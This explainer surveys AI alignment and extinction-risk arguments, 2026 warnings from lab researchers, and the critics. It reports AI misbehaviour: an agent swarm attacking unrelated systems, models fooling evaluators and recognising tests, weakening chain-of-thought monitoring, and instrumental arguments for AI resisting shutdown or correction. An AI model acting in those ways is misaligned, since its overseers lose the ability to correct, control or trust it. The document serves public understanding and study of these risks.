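# AI Alignment and Human Survival: The Claims, the Hopes for AGI, and the Critics

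## What is being claimed about AI and human survival

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its makers or users intend, and act acceptably in situations their instructions don't cover. Many AI scientists and company leaders say that humanity's survival may depend on how well this work goes for the most advanced systems, and on how carefully people build and use them. Others have great hopes for these systems, or see them as a powerful technology that governments and companies can manage. Some geographers object that talk of extinction hides damage that AI already does to people and places, as do equity critics, who judge AI by who gains, who suffers and who decides.

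### How the systems work

Most of the systems in dispute are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes how developers make one.

The model contains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, or "weight", which is a number. In pre-training, developers feed the network text from across the internet and have it predict the next word. Given "she put the kettle on the", the network produces a probability for every word it might add. If the next word in the text is "stove" and the network rated it unlikely, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise its probability. The process then repeats for each following word. A training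 run covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

A network needs more than grammar to predict the next word well. To finish a sentence from a chemistry textbook, it needs weights that capture some chemistry. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes this point to Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*. He says that next-word prediction, though a single task, forces the model to learn a good deal about the world.

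Developers then refine the model. In one method, people rate its answers, and the algorithm makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers in place of human raters. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. This "chain of thought" improves results on hard problems and lets the people who oversee the model read those steps.

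Developers choose the text, the ratings and the checks used to train a model, and an algorithm finds weights that score well. No one writes the model's aims into it line by line. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour, and much of the worry about human survival starts from this problem.

A chatbot only gives text to a person, while an AI agent can also act on the user's behalf. Developers connect the agent's model to software that can open web pages, run programs and keep notes. The model produces an instruction, such as opening a booking site. The software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, and the model produces the next instruction. This repeats until the task ends. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a demonstration in which OpenAI's Astra model formatted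 a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. A user who dislikes a chatbot's advice can ignore it, but an agent may have booked the court before the user can object.

### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do about as wide a range of mental tasks as a person, and do them at least as well. There is no agreed test for it, and definitions differ. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines it only in terms of economically valuable work. At the launch of Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it might mark AGI's arrival. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, replied in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* that there must be trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra cannot.

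Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Musser explains that how many kinds of task an AI can attempt is separate from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the earliest large language models could attempt almost anything but did most of it badly. A superintelligence would have both breadth and skill. For example, it would design a vaccine, argue a court case and plan a military campaign better than the best specialist in each.

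Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game, and the coin was always in the same spot during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The researchers had rewarded the right thing, but the agent still learned the wrong goal. Sometimes the reward itself is flawed. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making more of them correct.

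An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Doomsday tech*, an AFP explainer published by Prothom Alo, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says a future AI that treats people as an obstacle to its goals could, for example, use robots to make and spread new pathogens. The definition also covers futures in which people survive but no longer have a say in what happens to them. Either outcome could follow from loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Loss of control also has milder forms, so the term does not mean the same thing as existential risk.

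Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model to be trained with other models playing a significant role in supervision. This is only a partial example, because in full recursive self-improvement AI would do the research from start to finish, with each generation building the next.

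### From Turing to 2023

The worry is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, raised it around 1951 in a talk to the '51 Society in Manchester (Turing (1951), in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*). The mathematician Norbert Wiener stated it more exactly in the journal *Science*. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with a program that learned to play checkers and could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Such a machine is not limited to what its designer knows, and it may work so fast that people understand what it is doing only once the damage is done. It also follows its instructions literally. An automatic factory told to maximise its output of bottles might bankrupt its owner with unsold stock before the owner finds out that production should have stopped six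 months earlier. Wiener applied the same reasoning to a machine trained on war games, which might win on points at the cost of national survival. He was describing what is now called the alignment problem when he wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Such a machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention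 people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that one would be built before 2000, but this did not happen. The writer Vernor Vinge later quoted the passage at length in *Technological Singularity*, and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted a book, *Superintelligence*, to the danger of such machines.

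The argument reached the wider public in 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT. In March, Elon Musk and many people in the field signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google over fears about AI, TechSpot reported that spring. At the end of May, hundreds of scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

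### Four claims in one

By October of that year Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) could describe a debate among factions that mostly promoted their own view without acknowledging any other. Part of the confusion comes from running together four different claims:

- AGI is near, or already here.
- AI of that kind, or what comes after it, could end humanity.
- Alignment and careful handling decide whether it does.
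- The matter therefore deserves priority over other problems with AI.

A person can believe that AGI has arrived without seeing it as a threat. Agüera y Arcas counts the first large language models as AGI, and if that is the right use of the word, humanity has lived alongside AGI for years. Peter Norvig of Stanford University, who co-wrote a 2023 essay with him arguing this, also signed the extinction statement. These positions are consistent because the danger may lie in later and stronger systems. Russell told AFP that fears of extinction do not concern current systems at all. Someone who expects AGI in fifty years, or who thinks the term is useless, can still believe that machines much more capable than people would be dangerous.

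The claim that AI could end humanity also leaves open how likely that is. The claim would be true even if the chance of extinction were one in a million, but few people would change their spending over a risk that small. The case for action would be much stronger at one in ten. Agreement that a catastrophe is possible therefore settles very little without an estimate of its likelihood, and experts disagree widely about that.

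Thorough pessimists and thorough optimists can both deny that alignment and handling decide the outcome, for opposite reasons. The pessimists think no method will control a superintelligence, so care in building one only changes when disaster comes. The optimists think AI will stay under control without any special effort. Handling matters separately from alignment because an AI system that does exactly what its user wants would help a user who wants to commit a massacre. Russell thinks that for the next year or two, human misuse is a greater risk than AI escaping control.

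The claim that AI's threat to human survival should take priority over other problems does not follow from the other claims alone. It also requires judging that money and attention are scarce enough for the problems to compete, and that work done now would help later. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* and wanted the industry to face the threat to human existence as well.

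### Who accepts which claim

The table sorts the five main positions by these claims. It describes tendencies, and individuals often straddle the lines.

| Position | AGI is near or here | It could end humanity | Alignment and handling decide | Priority over other AI problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival claim | Often accepts; does not depend on it | Accepts | Accepts | Usually accepts |
| AGI hopes | Usually accepts | Divided | Accepted by those who see a danger | Divided |
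| Manageable technology | Divided | Doubts it, or thinks it avoidable | Accepts that handling matters | Rejects |
| Geographers | Leave it open | Leave it open | Stress responsibility for present harms | Reject |
| Equity critics | Often reject the concept | Mostly set it aside | Object to who does the deciding | Reject |

Hope and fear about AI overlap more than the labels suggest. Writing for OpenAI in *The Work Now Within Reach*, Friar (2026) describes breakthroughs in human achievement and whole new markets. Yet OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, signed the extinction statement, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Good (1965) had already expressed both views, arguing that human survival depended on the machine and that the machine's usefulness depended on its docility. People within this camp disagree mostly about how much the danger should slow them down.

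Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that the situation with AI is still controllable and that percentage forecasts of doom are "absolutely unscientific". He also wants governments to regulate AI nimbly. He agrees with Russell that how AI is handled matters, but they disagree about how bad the worst case is and whether anyone can estimate its probability.

The geographers object mainly to which harms the warning prioritizes. McLean (2024), in *Responsibility, care and repair in/of AI*, reads the extinction statement as a sign that technology capitalists take too little responsibility for the environmental and social harms their products already cause. In McLean's view, the signatories point to a future risk when they could be naming their own part in present damage. This criticism concerns what the warning leaves out and who gave it, so it doesn't bear on whether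 AI might one day kill everyone.

Equity critics often dispute the idea of AGI itself. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, in *How AI Fails Us*, argue that the dominant vision of AI, in which large autonomous systems outperform people in field after field, wrongly treats intelligence as autonomous rather than social, and tends to concentrate power and resources in an engineering elite. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites researchers who question the motives behind claims about AGI and their scientific standing, and others who dispute the notions of "intelligence" and "generality". If these critics are right, the statement "AGI is near" is closer to meaningless than false. The claim that AI is dangerous is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because a system that could break into any computer network and resist every attempt to shut it down would be a threat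 whether or not it met anybody's definition of general intelligence.

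## What AI scientists and company leaders have said

### The statement of May 2023

The best-known version of the survival claim is a 22-word sentence declaring that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety, its signatories include three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are also the most cited computer scientists. Executives from Microsoft and Google, professors at Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia also signed, but no leader of Meta did. People signed as individuals, so the sentence did not commit any company to anything.

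The center deliberately kept the statement short. It wrote in the introduction that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI, and that a succinct text might overcome this and show how many experts shared the concern. A short text also lets people who disagree about nearly everything else sign together. The sentence gives no probability or date, doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction, and doesn't mention alignment or ask anyone to slow down. Only the press release specifies that the danger comes from advanced, future systems. The signatures are good evidence that many experts thought the risk worth serious attention in 2023, but they don't show how large those experts thought it was.

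### What changed for Amodei

By 2026 some of the same people were making much more specific claims. In January, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. In September, he listed loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption among the risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He still thought that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but over the preceding months he had become convinced that companies must make their models more capable at a slower pace.

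Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly, he writes, because recursive self-improvement is starting to happen. Without restraint, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

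That forecast concerns systems more capable than the ones in the incident. The damage it describes is economic, potentially hundreds of billions of dollars, and far short of extinction. Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing beyond that if AI becomes more powerful without guardrails. He writes as the head of his company and in places commits it to action, starting with the first step of a three-step plan for slowing down.

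Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023, but he thinks slowing AI down made little sense then because it was unclear how anyone would use the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he believes even one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

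This explains why a pause in 2023 would have done little for alignment research, but it could have had other uses. Amodei also says that a slower pace would give the public more time to decide how to use AI. A pause in 2023 would have done the same. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety was already arguing that year for putting guardrails and institutions in place before the danger arrived. A supporter of the 2023 pause can therefore agree with Amodei about how weak the models were and still think that governments lost three useful years.

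### "An Alien Mind"

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reached a similar conclusion the same month in *An Alien Mind*. Based on results inside the company, he strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He foresees jumps in ability over the next few years at least as large as those of the past three, and he is concerned that no one is prepared for the consequences. He thinks an AI system becomes very dangerous once it surpasses people at enough things, even if it doesn't match them at everything.

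Much of his essay explains why he thinks alignment remains unsolved. Developers have two main ways of training a model to behave well. One is to have a judge, usually another AI, compare the model's actions with a written specification and reward those that fit. This can work very well in the average case, but the model may behave badly in situations its training didn't cover. The other is to choose training text that encourages good conduct and rely on the model to generalise from it. But if developers then train the model hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves them.

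Since neither method is dependable, OpenAI relies heavily on reading the model's chain of thought. The company tries not to reward or penalise what the model writes there, so that training gives it no direct incentive to hide anything. Pachocki reports that this check is getting weaker. The models' reasoning is now mixed with their messages to people and to other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. The models are also becoming better at manipulating their own reasoning, and much better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning.

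He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the companies share safety standards. He gives no odds of extinction, and he most wants to prevent people from losing control of the future. Like Amodei, he speaks partly for his company. He promises that OpenAI will hold back further scaling "as needed", but presents his conclusion about the labs as his own belief.

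He thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful and well-aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI. He also writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, which he considers the only way to stay at the frontier, though he doubts that a great acceleration is right for the field as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, welcomed the warning but found the focus on self-improvement troubling. Mowshowitz would prefer models that are worse at improving themselves and better at medical research, and observes that competition pushes companies the other way. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026).

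### Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton

These essays came from people who were staying in their jobs, but Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. That day he accused both companies on X of "gambling with our lives". His main charge, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, was that the two firms care more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

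In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He gave no probability. He was referring to systems he expects soon, which would be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI haven't taken in what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it well but are locked in a race to get there first.

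Coxon also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but he was more restrained in an interview the next day. He said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. This prediction is harder to test than an accusation that the company has already done something wrong.

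Several Anthropic employees backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him saying that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The percentage is Hubinger's personal view, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stresses that Anthropic has not adopted it. His remark about the missing plan, however, describes the company's own work, a large part of which he leads.

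"The risk from present models is low," Hubinger wrote, as quoted by the British radio station Gaydio. His 10% estimate mostly reflects his worry about a future superintelligence that emerges from recursive self-improvement. He thinks this self-improvement is happening faster than people at the company expected.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing models that are hard for people to check, gave a shorter timeframe and a wider range of outcomes. He wrote that developers think AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years, and that senior employees tend to be the most concerned. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* notes that he, too, was speaking in a personal capacity. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was vaguer in a lecture at Oxford in May. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There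 Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone* reports that he said the chance of AI killing everyone was not zero and that humanity would be better off if it could slow the technology down.

The day after Coxon resigned, a BBC presenter asked Hinton, who no longer speaks for any AI company, whether he believed there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. He replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. He said AI could cause chaos just by talking to people and could also design dangerous viruses. The 10% figure was the presenter's, and Hinton said in the same answer that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. In an earlier interview, covered in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he called all such numbers "just gut feelings".

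### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and later worked on AI for the US government. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind the company, on September 9, 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned that day of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

His argument starts with the full automation of AI research, which he thinks could take several months to several years. If recursive self-improvement is then strong enough to overcome the usual limits, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade, and he thinks this would produce superintelligence. Developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which may teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He expects that people would permanently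 lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment, and that most people "could die" as a result.

Christiano has given several figures for this risk, which the table lists alongside those of Hubinger, Hinton and Amodei. Older estimates come from *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023), *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026). *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) and *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) report what Christiano said in November.

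| Speaker | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, May 2023 | AI takeover, with many or most people dead | None given | 10–20% | Bove |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | Axios |
| Hinton, by October 2025 | Human extinction | Three decades | 10–20% | Snoswell and colleagues |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | A decade | Over 10% | Axios |
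| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | A decade | About 10% | NDTV Profit |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% | Christiano |
| Christiano, November 2026, lecture | Misaligned AI ends normal life through death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | Maybe 20% | Wilkins |
| Christiano, November 2026, lecture | AI takeover, if developers build as fast and as easily as they can | None given | A coin flip | Wilkins |
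| Christiano, November 2026, podcast | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Constantin |

These numbers are estimates of different things. A loss of control might leave many people alive, and "really, really badly" doesn't specify an outcome. Christiano's coin flip assumes that developers take no care, so it doesn't contradict his lower figures. His 10% covers only a takeover, while his 20% also includes people who die or suffer as a side effect.

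Some of the estimates do seem to have changed, though. Hinton now accepts roughly the same figure for one decade that he used to give for three. Christiano's estimate for the coming year more than doubled between September and November, if "loss of control" in his statement and "takeover" in the podcast mean about the same event. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. An estimate that can double in two months isn't a measurement, and Christiano had already written that his figures express subjective beliefs and don't come from a precise model.

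In November, speaking as a private citizen, he proposed that developers stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take 6 to 12 months. Otherwise, he argued, if American companies later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their methods and race ahead. He admitted that few people share this view.

### The charge of marketing

Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, while OpenAI was preparing its own offering. Axios reported that many people saw the post as either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Those who suspect marketing think such a warning also promotes the technology, since a machine that could overpower humanity could presumably also do a great deal of paid work.

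Regulation gives the companies another possible motive. Large companies can afford audits and security rules that would put a small rival out of business, so critics suspect Anthropic and OpenAI of inviting laws that would protect their lead. An agreed slowdown could also protect it if every company kept its current position. Amodei says coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He means this to reassure companies, which are more likely to accept a plan that doesn't ruin them, but a market leader would also want such a plan.

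People most often answer this charge by pointing to resignations. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, and he told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but his warning accuses that company of recklessness, which would be an unlikely way to promote it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, lists earlier departures over safety, including Hinton's from Google in 2023 and Jan Leike's from OpenAI in 2024. These are weaker evidence of financial sacrifice, because people who leave after years of work have usually secured their shares.

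Others who give the same warning have no AI product to sell. Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further than anyone at the companies, arguing that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. He is selling a book with that message in its title, but the policy he advocates would shut down the companies' main line of business.

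The worry also predates the share offerings. Turing and Wiener raised it before there was an AI industry. Amodei and Christiano wrote an influential paper on AI safety together in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Money may affect when and how forcefully they speak now, but it can't easily explain why they first raised the concern.

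Some of the proposals would require sacrifices from the speakers' own firms. Christiano wants OpenAI to stop work on algorithms that its rivals would like to have. Amodei has committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, whether or not competitors do the same. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan also reflects poorly on a company that markets itself on safety.

The companies' behaviour doesn't always match their statements. Axios describes them as going full speed ahead while they practically beg for regulation or a global pause. In the week of Hubinger's post, Gaydio cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. Wilkins asks why someone who believes what Christiano believes would sit on OpenAI's board.

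Christiano had said when he joined that the company could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. People who expect a rival to build the dangerous machine anyway can sincerely fear it and keep working, in the hope that they will be more careful. This reasoning is also very convenient for anyone who wants to keep a well-paid job, and outsiders can't easily tell who is sincere and who is self-serving.

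### What a motive can show

If every executive who warns of extinction were thinking only of the share price, that would be a good reason to give their word little weight. The warning could still be true, because people often have selfish reasons to say true things. Wiener made a version of the argument that a superintelligence would be hard to control, and the executives' motives make that argument no stronger or weaker.

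Company leaders also have reasons to understate the danger. A frightening product can put off customers and lead to laws the company doesn't like, and Coxon says executives do tone down their fears in public. It isn't obvious whether these incentives lead them to overstate or understate the danger overall.

Coxon's lost shares suggest that he means what he says, but sincere people can be wrong. The writer Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. The endorsements from Hubinger, Marks and other Anthropic staff are also not independent of each other. These employees see much of the same evidence, and may have gone into alignment research because they already feared superintelligence.

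The size of a post's audience is also a poor guide to whether its claims are true. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, while Leike's, which Lichtenberg calls nearly identical, drew 6.1 million in 2024. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to public anger over data centers and partly to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Such a cascade can spread true beliefs as easily as false ones.

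A speaker's motives matter most when outsiders can't check the claim. Axios thinks it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen unreleased models, but its editors concede that such vague warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". Pachocki's expectation of recursive self-improvement depends partly on results that only people inside OpenAI can inspect, so readers have to place some trust in him and his employer. Amodei's alarm about the Hugging Face incident requires less trust because METR, an outside evaluator, has investigated what the agents did.

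## The argument that survival depends on alignment

Behind the warnings lies an argument that outsiders can examine without seeing any unreleased model. It has six steps:

1. People can build AI far more capable than themselves.
2. They have strong incentives to build and deploy it.
3. Training selects for behaviour and doesn't specify goals, so the AI may end up with goals that nobody intended.
4. Most goals give an AI reasons to keep running, gain resources and resist correction.
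5. A capable enough AI could succeed at this.
6. The loss would be permanent.

If everything else in the list holds, the outcome depends on whether the AI has the right goals, and alignment is the task of giving it those goals.

Three books have brought the argument to a wide audience, and they identify different sources of danger. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) relies on the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with any final goal, so a machine won't become kind just by becoming clever. The stock example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Christian Tarsney traces this example to Bostrom in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025).

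Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) focuses more on objectives that people choose badly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), quotes Russell's example of a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because that is the quickest way to run the trials. Russell would rather build machines that are unsure what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence about it.

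Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that present methods can't reliably give a superintelligence any chosen objective, good or bad. They want an international treaty to shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that people who worry about AI offer no standard argument to answer. They wrote it for the website of the AI company Mechanize after critics told them that their work would destroy the world. But at least one version of the argument, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), spells out every premise. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked what would happen by 2070 so that many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified.

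### Building and deploying it

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They need not outperform people at everything. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to predict how gaining power would help those plans.

The human brain is unlikely to be the upper limit of intelligence. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run about two billion cycles in that time. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These differences don't prove that anyone will find a design that surpasses human intelligence, but they make it hard to believe that humans will always stay ahead.

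Thorstad has questioned elsewhere whether systems powerful enough to disempower humanity are feasible by 2070. One of his reasons is that good research ideas get harder to find as a field matures, which would slow any AI that tried to improve itself. This objection counts against the intelligence explosion Good imagined, but less against Carlsmith's argument, which relies little on sudden self-improvement. Slower progress would still produce such systems, but later, leaving more time to prepare.

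In 2021, Carlsmith's main doubt about incentives was that companies might not need AI that plans, because collections of specialised programs could perhaps do most jobs. This looks less likely now that the leading companies compete to sell AI agents.

### Goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Kraus (2025), reviewing their book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, explains that they compare engineers to parents. Parents know how to make a baby but can't predict from its DNA how the child will behave, and engineers who train a model can do little better at predicting its behavior from its billions of weights.

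These goals needn't involve feelings. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces and lays traps, so Yudkowsky and Soares say it "wants" to win. They expect any training for success to produce this kind of wanting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as pursuing a goal.

But success in training doesn't show which goal the system has learned. Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, yet humans came to crave ice cream, which doesn't help much with either. A system that developers reward for being helpful might likewise learn a goal that merely coincided with helpfulness during training.

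Thorstad thinks the known examples are too simple to support such a large fear. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys was placed where keys were plentiful, and it collected the keys and ignored the chests. He doubts that a system trained on nearly all of human knowledge would make such a mistake. He also tried Russell's cancer example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused, and explained that the point was to save lives and prevent suffering.

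This is a good answer to the worry that AI will take orders too literally, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky and Soares, because a system can understand what people mean by "good" without aiming at it. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent won't convince it that it should win.

Kraus instead objects that evolution is a poor model for AI development. Unlike evolution, AI development is run by engineers who can pause it to run tests and make changes, and by companies that have to turn the results into a product customers will buy. The difference is real, but engineers can only correct what they notice. Amodei reports in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's tests as tests. A badly aligned model that could do this might behave well until testing ended.

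### Instrumental convergence

An AI with the wrong goal isn't necessarily a threat to humanity. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electricity grid and supplies only town A during certain storms, though its designers meant it to supply town B as well. The people of town B may suffer badly, but everyone else is safe. The AI could threaten people more widely if it hacked into outside computers to plan its deliveries, or stopped engineers from disconnecting it.

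Bostrom claims that a very wide range of goals would lead an AI to do things like this. An instrumental goal is a means to some further end, and he calls one "convergent" if achieving it would help with many ends in many situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals. His list, which follows earlier work by Steve Omohundro, includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

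Russell summarizes the argument by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot sent for coffee can't deliver it if someone switches it off, so a robot that plans well enough has a reason to stay on, even if it doesn't fear death. The same logic gives such an AI a reason to keep its current goals. A paperclip-making AI can foresee that there will be fewer paperclips if someone reprograms it to dislike them.

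Very simple agents have found useful resources without any direct reward for doing so. Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AIs played hide-and-seek in a simulated world of blocks and ramps. The hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could climb them, although they earned points only for staying out of sight.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks this argument is wrong about where drives come from. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek power because of how they evolved, and that AI won't share this history. Amodei takes LeCun's view to be that a rogue AI is about as plausible as a murderous robot vacuum cleaner, because neither would have a source for such an impulse.

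Carlsmith replies that the argument doesn't start from human nature. The coffee robot would still have a reason to stay on even if no human had ever wanted power. He thinks a related argument for LeCun's side is stronger. Evolution never tried to breed power-seeking out of people, whereas developers can train against it, and this may not be very hard. One danger is that power-seeking often helps with the tasks that developers reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that if developers penalise only the cases they see, they may reward a system for seeking power discreetly.

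Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that much follows from this. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Bostrom infers what an agent will probably pursue from what would help it. To argue that this leads to catastrophe, his followers must add that the agent will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim.

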